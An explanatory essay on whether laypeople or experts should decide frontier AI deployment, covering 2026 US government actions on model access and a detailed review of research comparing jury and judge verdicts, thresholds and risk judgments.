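# Should laypeople or experts decide who may deploy frontier AI systems?

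## Who decides today who may deploy or use frontier AI?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the list changes every few months. In the United States, the leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a hospital's network can also help someone break into it. Mainly because of this risk, American officials began in 2026 to take part in decisions that companies had previously made alone.

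People who discuss "who controls AI" tend to conflate three decisions. The deployment decision is whether a company releases a model and with what conditions, if any. The access decision is which people or organisations may use a model that is not open to everyone. The third decision is whether to withdraw a model that customers already use. In 2026, different people made these decisions under different powers.

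Licensing forbids an activity, such as running a nuclear power station, until an authority permits it. Critics speak of "de facto licensing" when companies wait for an official's consent even though no law requires them to, and much of the American argument in 2026 was about whether that phrase fits. Several writers have proposed giving a role to laypeople, meaning people without professional training in the subject, usually through panels of citizens chosen by lot.

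### What the companies decide

AI companies have restricted access to their own models for years. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence institute RUSI, traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages to give people time to assess it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to a handful of partners in a scheme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI ran a similar scheme, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model, and each company chose its own partners.

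Companies have also chosen to pause their own work. In August, OpenAI paused activities with its coming model Astra because its tests could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, as MacRumors reported in *OpenAI Delays Next Major AI Model 'Astra' Over Critical Hacking Concerns* (2026). OpenAI had rated its earlier models one level lower, at "High", and its own Preparedness Framework calls for extra safeguards above that level. Only days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two rivals made different choices in the same month, each by its own standards. By the autumn, OpenAI had ended its pause and released versions of Astra.

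An accord of 29 September leaves this arrangement in place. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee at each company to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and some of its steps repeat what the companies already did.

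### Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, is the main public document on the federal role. Trump signed it as Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under the order, several agencies create classified tests of AI models' cybersecurity capabilities and use them to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting White House advisers and other agencies, decides whether a model crosses it and is therefore a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two together choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model early.

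Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", so the government gets access before even the first outside customers. RUSI calls this a "preview of the preview". Several news reports instead describe the 30 days as a review before public release. The tests measure only cyber capability, so a model that made biological weapons easier to build but was unremarkable at hacking would not count as covered under the order.

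All of this is voluntary on paper. Section 3(c) of Trump's order rules out reading it as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the weaknesses of a voluntary design: a major developer may decline to take part, officials may draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review may be too short to find the risks. The Commerce Department already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

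### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the government used a different power, export control. Export control law restricts the transfer of sensitive technology abroad and also treats sharing it with a foreign national in the United States as an export. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use, on 9 June. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

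Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, says that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that the company switched off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The advocacy group Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) gives the deadline as ninety minutes, citing a complaint that a legal-technology firm filed against the government. The research firm Gartner described the episode as the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

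The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards, that consisted essentially of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its faults. Anthropic said that other companies' models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak, and that applying this standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the letter gave outsiders no evidence they could use to check its claims. But its complaint about procedure does not depend on those technical claims. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

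On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, writing that "a license is no longer required" to export the models, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had first agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Lutnick's "no longer" implies that for eighteen days the Commerce Department had operated licensing in the strict sense for foreign users of two frontier models, despite Trump's disclaimer on 2 June.

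OpenAI also limited a release at the administration's request, announcing GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June for a small group of partners only. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, wrote that only customers approved by the administration could use it. OpenAI said that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which might mean something weaker than approval. The company also said that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI launched the model broadly the next day.

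### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

In Executive Order 14409, Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute fixes. The government launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. Protect Democracy points out that it has no new statutory authority. The order's description of the clearinghouse does not mention who may use a model.

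CNBC nonetheless reported that week that Gold Eagle would be used for exactly that. Its report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two anonymous people familiar with the matter for the claim in its title, and one source for the claim that future partner lists will need explicit government approval. An unnamed White House official denied that the government gives approvals at all, and told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) makes the same claim as CNBC's sources, but it draws on CNBC's report and adds no evidence of its own.

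Section 3(b) of the order has developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners", so the government's stated policy is to take part in access decisions at any company that joins. It remains unclear whether a company could keep a partner whom officials reject, and trying to do so would be risky after what happened to Anthropic in June.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework for reviewing models. They finished it on time but kept it secret. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went over the framework with officials in Washington on 4 August.

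Outsiders know about the framework only from leaks. According to Axios's sources in *Scoop*, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the 30 days, a company must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Various administration officials carry out the review, and no single office is in charge. The framework was still hidden on 10 September, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unknowns including which models it covers and who has seen it.

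In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Conner argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step creates one. Conner's reason is that every developer has watched the government take Anthropic's models off the market and will treat its "requests" with that in mind. Conner also worries about favouritism, because without public rules an administration could name one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's. The Foundation for American Innovation, which comes from a different political camp, had reached the same conclusion earlier. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, describes the order as a de facto involuntary preapproval regime.

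The label fits June and July, when Anthropic could not serve foreign users without the government's consent and OpenAI waited for that consent before a general launch. There is less evidence that it fits later releases. The document that might settle the question is secret, and on 29 September Trump promised not to support "guardrails" on AI. It seems that a company can still decide alone not to release a model, but it probably cannot count on releasing one of the most capable closed models if the government objects.

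### State, European and Chinese rules

Under California's Senate Bill 53, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims, as Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026). New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. None of the three states requires companies to get permission before releasing a model. The European Union doesn't either, though Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act allow its AI Office to demand documents, evaluate models and appoint independent experts to help. RUSI favours the European powers in one respect, because they are set out in a published statute, whereas outsiders cannot see the American threshold. China comes closest to requiring a licence. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing with the internet regulator for public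 services that could sway opinion, and in practice companies complete the filing before they launch. Li writes in *AI's new gatekeepers* (2026) that Washington and Beijing are both tightening control over frontier models.

### Do laypeople have any part?

Executive Order 14409 gives the public no role. It names cabinet secretaries, agency heads, White House advisers, AI developers and infrastructure operators. Under its closing provisions, it creates no right that anyone could enforce in court. The September accord adds auditors and board members. Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", but did not suggest that ordinary citizens would sit on it.

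Laypeople come closest to having a role through the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will "reach out" to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, as well as to AI companies, which is consultation at most. Its announced members are all officials, including Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Citizens can also request government records, as Protect Democracy did on 7 August, when it asked for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement.

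The officials who decide under the present system, however, are laypeople in the technical sense. Lutnick came to the Commerce Department from finance, and Clayton is a lawyer. They take advice from subject experts, here AI evaluators and security researchers, but are not trained in the subject themselves. Unlike citizens drawn by lot, they hold office, answer to the president and can see classified evidence. The June 2026 choice is therefore not an example of a decision by either subject experts or randomly chosen citizens.

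### Why courts are a useful comparison

Courts have long let laypeople decide hard, high-stakes questions. Jurors, usually drawn at random, decide apart from the judge whether a chemical caused an illness, a surgeon was careless, or a defendant is guilty of murder. Researchers have asked presiding judges what verdict they would have given in the same trials. AI policy has no comparable record of lay and professional decisions on the same evidence.

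A trial also separates three jobs that AI companies and agencies tend to combine. Expert witnesses provide evidence, such as a toxicologist's account of what a given dose does to the liver, but have no vote on the verdict. The judge applies the rules, including by deciding what evidence the jury may hear and explaining the law to it. The jury decides on behalf of the community. When an AI company considers releasing a new model, its own staff test the model under the company's own framework, and its managers, who stand to profit from a release, make the decision. Under the executive order, national security agencies likewise design the test, set the threshold and determine which models cross it. If these jobs were separated as they are in a trial, a panel of citizens would need to hear evidence from AI evaluators but would not have to replace them.

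The comparison is limited because a trial judge is an expert in law but seldom in the subject of the evidence. In a dispute about toxicology, judge and jury are both laypeople who listen to toxicologists. The judge's position is therefore closer to Lutnick's than to an AI evaluator's. If juries usually decide as judges would, that is evidence of how ordinary citizens compare with trained and experienced decision-makers, but it does not show that citizens would judge a model's risks as well as an AI evaluator does.

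The other limit is that most verdicts concern past acts, which leave documents, injuries and witnesses, while a deployment decision concerns what may happen once millions of people use a model. Some of the possible harms have never occurred. Courts also have a fixed decision threshold, which is how probable a fact must seem before the jury acts on it. The threshold is "more likely than not" in most civil cases and "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal ones. No American statute sets how probable a disaster must be before an official should keep a model off the market, and two people who agree on the probability may still disagree about the release.

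## How often do juries and judges disagree, and why?

Jury deliberations are secret, so when Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the University of Chicago studied juries in the 1950s, they questioned judges instead. The judge in each criminal trial reported the jury's verdict and the verdict he or she would have given without a jury. When the two differed, the judge explained why the jury might have disagreed. *The American Jury* (1966) presents the results from 555 judges, who reported on 3,576 trials in 47 states and the District of Columbia.

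Repeating the study required money and the cooperation of busy courts, and nobody managed it for decades. In 2000 and 2001 the National Center for State Courts, an American research organisation, collected questionnaires from judges, lawyers and jurors in felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2004) used 318 of these trials to check the earlier study's results. The organisers asked judges to record their own verdict before the jury returned, so that the jury's decision would not influence it.

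| Outcome | 1950s trials | 2000–2001 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Only the judge convicts | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Agreement rate | 78% | 75% |

Both columns count half of the hung juries, which reached no verdict, as convictions and half as acquittals. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) reports that Kalven and Zeisel did this on the advice of a prosecutor who guessed that about half of such cases eventually ended in a conviction.

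The agreement rate, the share of cases in which the jury's verdict matches the one the judge would have given, fell only slightly in half a century, and the drop could easily be due to chance. When the two disagreed, juries were usually more lenient than judges in both periods, but less so in the later trials. Excluding hung juries, Farrell and Givelber calculate that juries in the 1950s acquitted 86% of the defendants whom the judge would have acquitted. In 2000–2001 they acquitted only 67%, convicting 18 of the 55 defendants whom the judge would have acquitted.

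Kalven and Zeisel also surveyed civil trials, where judge and jury agreed about who should win in about 78% of cases. This figure doesn't cover agreement on how much money the winner should get. When they disagreed, juries favored plaintiffs about as often as judges did, so whatever makes juries lenient seems specific to criminal trials rather than a general trait of laypeople.

Agreement varied widely by location. Judge and jury agreed in 89% of trials in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, and in 88% in Los Angeles, but in only 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington. In Washington the judge alone would have convicted in 25 trials, and the jury alone convicted in 2. In Maricopa the jury was, if anything, harsher than the judge, convicting alone in 6 trials, while the judge alone would have convicted in 3. Eisenberg and colleagues are cautious about these contrasts because lawyers who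 know the habits of local juries will settle different cases before trial. A racial gap between judges and jurors does not seem to be enough to explain the low agreement in the Bronx, where 72% of the judges but only 14% of the jurors were white. Los Angeles also had a wide gap, with 79% of judges and 36% of jurors white, yet agreement there was high.

All these rates compare a real verdict with a hypothetical one. A judge whose answer on a form has no effect on the defendant may consider the evidence less closely than one who has to decide the case. In South Korea, the judge's verdict is the real one, because juries only advise. Judges may also know things that the jury never heard, such as a defendant's criminal record.

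### Agreement beyond chance

A judge and a jury that both convict most defendants will often agree even if neither looks at the evidence. In the 1950s trials, judges would have convicted 83% of defendants and juries convicted 67%. If both had chosen verdicts at random at those rates, they would have agreed in about 61% of trials, with both convicting in 55.6% (0.83 × 0.67) and both acquitting in 5.6% (0.17 × 0.33).

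Cohen's kappa is a standard way to correct for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most agreement above chance that was possible:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the 1950s trials, kappa is (0.78 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.43. For the later trials, judges would have convicted 81% and juries 68%, so chance agreement is again about 61% and kappa is about 0.36. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) leaves out hung juries and gets 0.47 and 0.38, which count as only fair to poor on a common scale.

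That sounds much worse than "they agree in three cases out of four", but both descriptions are correct. Kappa probably understates agreement between judges and juries in general, though, because only contested cases reach a jury. Prosecutors drop the cases they can't win, and most defendants facing overwhelming evidence plead guilty. If judges and juries also decided those cases, they would agree far more often.

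### What disagreement implies about error

When a judge and a jury differ about whether a defendant is guilty, one of them is wrong. They differed in 22% of the 1950s trials, so their error rates must add up to at least 22%, an average of at least 11% each. The average is higher if they sometimes agree on the wrong verdict. This bound holds whether judges or juries are more accurate, so it doesn't show how the errors were split. Either group could have made all the errors in the trials where they differed.

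Spencer, a statistician, goes further by adding assumptions. Suppose that judge and jury are each right with probability p and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate r is

r = p² + (1 − p)²

and solving for p gives

p = ½ × (1 + √(2r − 1))

Without hung juries, r is 80% for the 1950s trials and 77% for the later ones. The formula then gives an accuracy of 89% and 87%. (The equation has a second solution, in which both sides are usually wrong, and Spencer sets it aside.)

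He treats these figures as upper limits on the accuracy of juries. Judge and jury hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar may fool both, and their shared error would then look like accuracy. He also thinks judges are at least as accurate as juries on average. The juries' figure for the later trials falls from 87% to 82% if judges are right 10 percentage points more often than juries, and rises to 92% if juries are right 10 points more often than judges. So the upper limit for juries depends partly on an assumption about whether judges or juries are more accurate, which is the question at issue.

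In the later questionnaires, judges and jurors also rated the strength of the evidence. Spencer (2007) uses these ratings in *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals*. He treats the defendant's true guilt as a hidden variable that affects both the verdicts and the ratings, and fits this model to the pattern of answers. He estimates that in every 100 trials, juries convicted about 7 innocent people and acquitted about 10 guilty ones, while judges would have convicted 10 or 11 innocent people and acquitted only 1 guilty one. By these estimates, judges were right 88% of the time and juries 83%, but the difference is no bigger than its standard error.

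If these estimates are roughly right, whether judges or juries decide better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Per 100 trials, juries convict 3.4 fewer innocent people than judges would, but acquit 8.5 more guilty ones. Judges therefore do better if the two mistakes are equally bad, while juries do better if a wrongful conviction is more than about two and a half times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Most people who accept the presumption of innocence would put the ratio higher than two and a half.

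The estimates are fragile. The estimated chance that a jury convicts an innocent defendant falls from 25% to 17% without the five trials in which jurors convicted despite rating the evidence of guilt as weak. The four courts were also not a random sample. "Guilt" in such a model may mean something between "did it" and "the evidence proved it", since judges and juries are both supposed to acquit when the proof is insufficient. Spencer calls the results "no basis for action other than future studies".

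### A higher threshold for conviction

Kalven and Zeisel thought that juries demand more proof than judges before they convict. If so, a judge and jury could disagree on a verdict even when both fully understand the case.

Let p be the probability that the defendant is guilty, as the decider sees it. Let C1 be the cost of acting wrongly, here convicting an innocent person, and C2 the cost of wrongly failing to act, here acquitting a guilty one. Convicting carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, because it is a mistake only if the defendant is innocent. Acquitting carries an expected cost of p × C2. Convicting is the better choice when

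(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, it is one half, which matches "more likely than not" in civil trials. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Someone who takes this to mean that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should convict only above 10/11, or 91%. Someone who thinks it is five times as bad should convict above 5/6, or 83%. Suppose a judge uses the lower threshold, a jury uses the higher one, and both think the defendant is 87% likely to be guilty. The judge convicts and the jury acquits, even though they agree on the evidence.

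The threshold for conviction depends only on how bad a wrongful conviction is relative to a wrongful acquittal. MacCoun (2005), in *Comparing Legal Factfinders*, argues that both errors are worse in a real trial than in a simulated one, so there is no obvious reason for the threshold to move. The same reasoning applies to the judges' hypothetical verdicts, which may have been careless but were not necessarily harsher than the verdicts they would have given on the bench.

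Eisenberg and colleagues tested the threshold explanation with ratings of the evidence on a seven-point scale, where 7 meant the strongest case for conviction. In trials that judges rated 4, the midpoint, the judges would have convicted 65% of the time, while juries convicted about half the time. At 5, the judges' rate was over 90% and the juries' was near 80%. The jurors' own ratings give the same result, so the gap doesn't appear only because judges' verdicts fit their own ratings better. Among trials that jurors rated in the middle of the scale, only the judge would have convicted in 37, and only the jury convicted in 10. With other factors held constant, moving from a jury to a judge raised the chance of conviction by at least 12 percentage points.

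The pattern did not hold in Maricopa or in cases where judges thought the evidence was weak. In those weak cases, judges were more willing than juries to acquit.

A survey from the 1970s conflicts with the idea that juries need more proof than judges to convict. Rita Simon and Linda Mahan asked 106 judges and 25 jurors to express "beyond reasonable doubt" as a percentage. The judges said 89% and the jurors 79%, which would make juries the harsher side. For the civil standard, the judges said 61% and the jurors 77%, so the jurors barely separated the two standards. The samples were small and the question was odd, and what people do in a trial seems a better guide to their threshold than a percentage they name in a survey. Still, researchers have inferred juries' higher threshold from verdicts, and nobody has observed it directly.

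Juries may instead find the same evidence less convincing. According to Spencer, judges and juries placed the evidence in the same broad band (weak, medium or strong) in only 56% of the later trials. A judge who has sat through hundreds of prosecutions may also use a seven-point scale differently from a juror at their first trial. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because someone who needs 91% certainty to convict and is 87% certain will acquit, as will someone who needs 83% and is 79% certain.

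The formula also applies to blocking the release of a frontier model, where C1 is the harm from blocking a safe model and C2 is the harm from releasing a dangerous one. An official who thinks the second error is nineteen times as bad as the first should block the release once the probability of danger passes 5%. A company manager who thinks it is four times as bad should block it only above 20%. If both put the probability at 10%, they will disagree, and more testing will resolve the disagreement only if it moves their estimate below 5% or above 20%. AI evaluators can improve the estimate of p, and they may know more than others about the harm each error would cause. But training in machine learning does not obviously help them decide how to weigh those harms against each other.

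### Complexity

In the 2000–2001 trials, juries mostly did not disagree with judges more often when cases were more complex. Judge and jury agreed in 76% of the trials whose evidence the judge thought simple and in 81% of those whose evidence the judge thought moderately complex. Complicated law also made little difference, with agreement at 78% where the judge rated the law simple and 72% where the judge rated it highly complex. People who distrust juries often suspect that they disagree with judges because they cannot follow the evidence, but if so, disagreement should have risen with complexity.

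The exception is trials in which judges rated the evidence as highly complex, which matter most for any comparison with AI. There were only 13 of these, and juries agreed with judges in 7 (54%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between a quarter and four-fifths. By contrast, judge and jury agreed in 13 of the 16 trials (81%) that jurors rated as highly complex. Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that complexity is not a promising explanation of the overall pattern, which seems right for ordinary felonies. But their data can't show much about evidence as technical as a frontier model's safety tests, because these trials contained almost none.

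Agreement with the judge is also an indirect measure of how well a jury understood the evidence. A confused jury may reach the judge's verdict by luck, or because the confusing evidence did not matter, so researchers have had to test comprehension in other ways.

### Values in close cases

Kalven and Zeisel sorted the reasons judges gave for their disagreements with juries. By their weighting, different views of the evidence accounted for 54% of the disagreements, and the jury's feelings about the defendant or the law accounted for 40%. The remaining 6% came from facts only the judge knew and one side having a much better lawyer.

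They combined the two main causes into what they called the liberation hypothesis. When the evidence clearly favors one side, the jury follows it. When the case is close, the doubt "liberates" jurors to follow their sense of what would be fair, and they acquit a sympathetic defendant whom a judge would have convicted. The hypothesis is flattering to juries in one way, because it implies that they ignore the law only where the facts leave room. But it rests entirely on what judges believed about jurors, and the later trials give some reason to doubt such beliefs. Judges in those trials predicted the jury's verdict correctly in 81% of cases, but in only 69% of the cases where they predicted an acquittal.

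Judges and juries disagree more often in close cases. In the part of Kalven and Zeisel's survey that asked about closeness, judge and jury agreed in 91% of the trials that the judge called clear and 59% of those the judge called close. Farrell and Givelber find the same two percentages for trials in 2000–2001 when they sort them by the jurors' opinion of whether the case was close. Researchers dispute whether feelings cause the disagreement in close cases.

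To test this, they used 289 of the later trials, in which jurors had rated how fair they found the law and the legally correct outcome, how much sympathy they felt for the defendant, and how much they worried about how a conviction would affect the defendant. If the hypothesis is right, these feelings should predict acquittals where the judge would have convicted, especially in close cases. When the judge thought the case was close, jurors' sense that the law was unfair predicted these acquittals. When the jurors thought it was close, neither their view of the law nor their sympathy for the defendant predicted them. Jurors also reported slightly more sympathy for defendants they had convicted than for those they had acquitted.

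The best predictor was whether the defendant had a criminal record. Juries acquitted against the judge's view in 30% of trials where the defendant had no record, compared with about 14% where there was one. Farrell and Givelber treat the lack of a record as evidence, and conclude that juries weigh the same facts differently from judges and do not give way to emotion. But a clean record makes a defendant easier to like as well as somewhat less likely to be guilty. When the statisticians Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair reanalysed Kalven and Zeisel's data in 2004, they found that judges tended to report jury sympathy where the defendant had no record. Defendants without a record are also freer to testify, and 68% of them did so in the later trials, which gave the jury more evidence to consider.

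The test is also weakened because jurors answered the questions after the verdict, when those who had acquitted no longer had any consequences to worry about. And jurors might not notice if sympathy had made the evidence look doubtful to them. Even so, what jurors report about themselves gives little support to the strong version of the hypothesis, in which they knowingly turn to sentiment when the evidence doesn't settle the case.

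### Twelve people against one

A jury differs from a judge because it consists of laypeople and because it decides as a group. Deciding as a group might by itself explain some of a jury's leniency. Suppose a randomly chosen member of the public, deciding alone, would convict 35% of the time in some doubtful case. A jury of twelve such people would usually start with a majority for acquittal, and the majority usually persuades the rest, so the jury would rarely convict.

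*Do Judges and Juries See Cases Differently?*, an unsigned analysis on a political science blog, uses a simulation to test whether group decision-making explains the gap between judges and juries. If each person has a 35% chance of voting guilty, a jury of twelve convicts only about 12% of the time. When that individual chance is high enough, the effect reverses, and the jury becomes slightly more likely to convict than one person would be. The analysis concludes that group decision-making explains part of the gap but not all of it. This is weak evidence, because the simulation gives every trial the same chance of a guilty vote, while the prosecution's case in real trials ranges from hopeless to overwhelming. The real figures used for comparison also seem to count the 2000–2001 trials twice. A proper test would compare juries with panels of several judges, or single judges with single laypeople,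 on the same cases.

Still, the two differences are hard to separate, and this would be a problem for AI proposals too. If a panel of citizens had been in Lutnick's place in June and had refused to issue the order against Anthropic, they might have refused because they were laypeople, or merely because they had to persuade one another. Several AI evaluators deliberating together might also have refused.

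### The judge as a benchmark

Kalven and Zeisel described the judge's view as a "baseline representing the law" and the jury's departures from it as a modest war with the law. They never claimed outright that the judge was right about the facts, but readers can easily get that impression. Robbennolt (2005), in *Evaluating Juries by Comparison to Judges*, questions whether the judge should be the benchmark. MacCoun, replying in the same journal, agrees that comparing judges and juries can show whether they differ but not who did better. He would presume the judge is right only on a narrow legal technicality.

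When a judge and jury disagree, it is hard to tell who was right, because trials are held precisely when nobody has an independent record of the truth. Judges seldom learn whether a defendant was guilty, unlike radiologists, who learn from the surgeon whether a tumour they saw was there. DNA testing has exposed some wrongful convictions, but those cases are unusual and may not resemble the rest. MacCoun notes that researchers can instead run experiments in which logic or statistics supplies a right answer, and see whether judges or laypeople come closer to it.

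The 2000–2001 trials contain one piece of weak evidence about guilt that did not depend on the jury's or the judge's verdict. Lawyers reported why each case had not ended in a plea bargain, and in 38% of cases the reason was that the defendant claimed to be innocent. The jury would not have known this. Some guilty people also claim to be innocent, but innocent people presumably do so more often. Juries acquitted 44% of the defendants in this group and 21% of the others, while judges would have acquitted 29% and 13%. Both juries' and judges' acquittal rates were roughly twice as high for the group claiming innocence, so by this measure neither looks better at identifying innocent defendants.

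Farrell and Givelber quote Robbennolt's review of the research, which found the decisions of judges and jurors "strikingly similar". This should reassure anyone who feared that juries decide by whim, though judges and juries may also share the same blind spots. The lack of a benchmark for correct decisions would be at least as serious a problem for AI. If a citizen panel and a company's safety team disagreed about releasing a model, a disaster after release might eventually show who was right, but if the company held the model back, nobody would find out what it would have done.

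## How do juries and judges treat risk, harm and money?

Agreement rates for civil trials show how often judge and jury would pick the same winner, but deciding whether to release a frontier model also requires weighing a harm that may never happen against benefits that probably will. Courts come closest to this task when a plaintiff accuses a company of taking a reckless risk. The jury decides whether the risk was acceptable and, if not, how much the company should pay. Compensatory damages make up for the plaintiff's loss, and punitive damages are added to punish reckless or malicious conduct and deter others from it.

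Exxon funded some of the best-known research on these decisions after a jury ordered it to pay $5 billion in punitive damages for the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The researchers disclosed the funding, and Exxon later cited their work in its appeal. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert (1999) vouches for the integrity of one of the researchers but warns that a sponsor can distort the overall picture by choosing which questions to fund.

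### Companies that put a price on safety

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after passengers in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. According to the economist Kip Viscusi in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the jury made the award partly because the company had compared the risk of such fires with the cost of changing the design.

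Government agencies make the same kind of comparison when they set safety standards. Suppose a safer part would cost a carmaker $40 million and prevent five deaths. If the company values a life at $5 million, it counts $25 million in benefits and leaves the part out. If it values a life at $10 million, it counts $50 million and installs the part.

Viscusi gave almost 500 citizens eligible for jury service a scenario about a car accident, varying whether and how the company had analysed the risk beforehand. Companies that had analysed the risk faced punitive damages more often, and even a sound analysis did not protect them. Those that followed government practice and put a higher value on life received larger penalties. *Corporate Risk Analysis* explains this as anchoring, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their estimate towards it. In another experiment, Viscusi (2002) found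 that mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow model instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards.

Punishing a company for its cost-benefit analysis may be legally defensible, however. Under standard jury instructions, a reckless defendant must have been conscious of a grave danger, and a memo that puts a price on the danger is excellent evidence of that. The instructions also require a gross departure from ordinary care, and a sound analysis should count as evidence against one. Jurors who punish a company despite a sound analysis seem either to neglect this second requirement or to reject the idea that a company may trade its customers' lives against its costs.

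Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, found that state judges made fewer errors than citizens in assessing damages, held fewer mistaken beliefs about risk, and were less attracted to eliminating a risk altogether. Consumers, for example, will pay more to cut the chance of injury from a household chemical from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, though the second change prevents twice as many injuries. Lempert doubts that this preference is irrational, because removing a risk entirely also removes the worry and the need for precautions.

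The judges' advantage over citizens may be smallest for the kind of risk that matters most here, a catastrophe caused by a frontier model. This would be a large loss with a small probability. Viscusi's *How Do Judges Think About Risk?* found systematic errors in a sample of almost 100 judges, particularly about such losses, and citizens also made their worst errors there. Viscusi recommends that judges get help from expert risk analysts.

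A lay panel that treated every written risk estimate as an admission of guilt would give AI developers a reason to stop writing them. But Lempert points out that if decision-makers consider only what a company knew at the time, companies benefit from not learning about risks.

### Judging a risk after the accident

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. The legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked students whether a city should pay for a drawbridge operator in winter, and 24% said yes. Among students who were told that a barge had since hit the bridge and caused damage along the river, 57% thought the city should have hired one. A warning about hindsight made no appreciable difference.

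Hastie and Viscusi (1998), in *What Juries Can't Do Well*, ran a similar experiment on 277 citizens and 95 judges. In their scenario, the US National Transportation Safety Board had ordered a railroad to stop running freight trains on a stretch of track until it made improvements. One group decided, before any accident, whether to lift the order. The other group learned that the trains had kept running legally because the order had not yet taken effect, and that one train had derailed and polluted a river. This group decided whether the railroad should pay punitive damages.

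Among citizens, 33% decided against the railroad before the accident and 67% after it. Among judges, 15% did so before and 25% after. Hastie and Viscusi concluded that judges should take over such decisions from juries.

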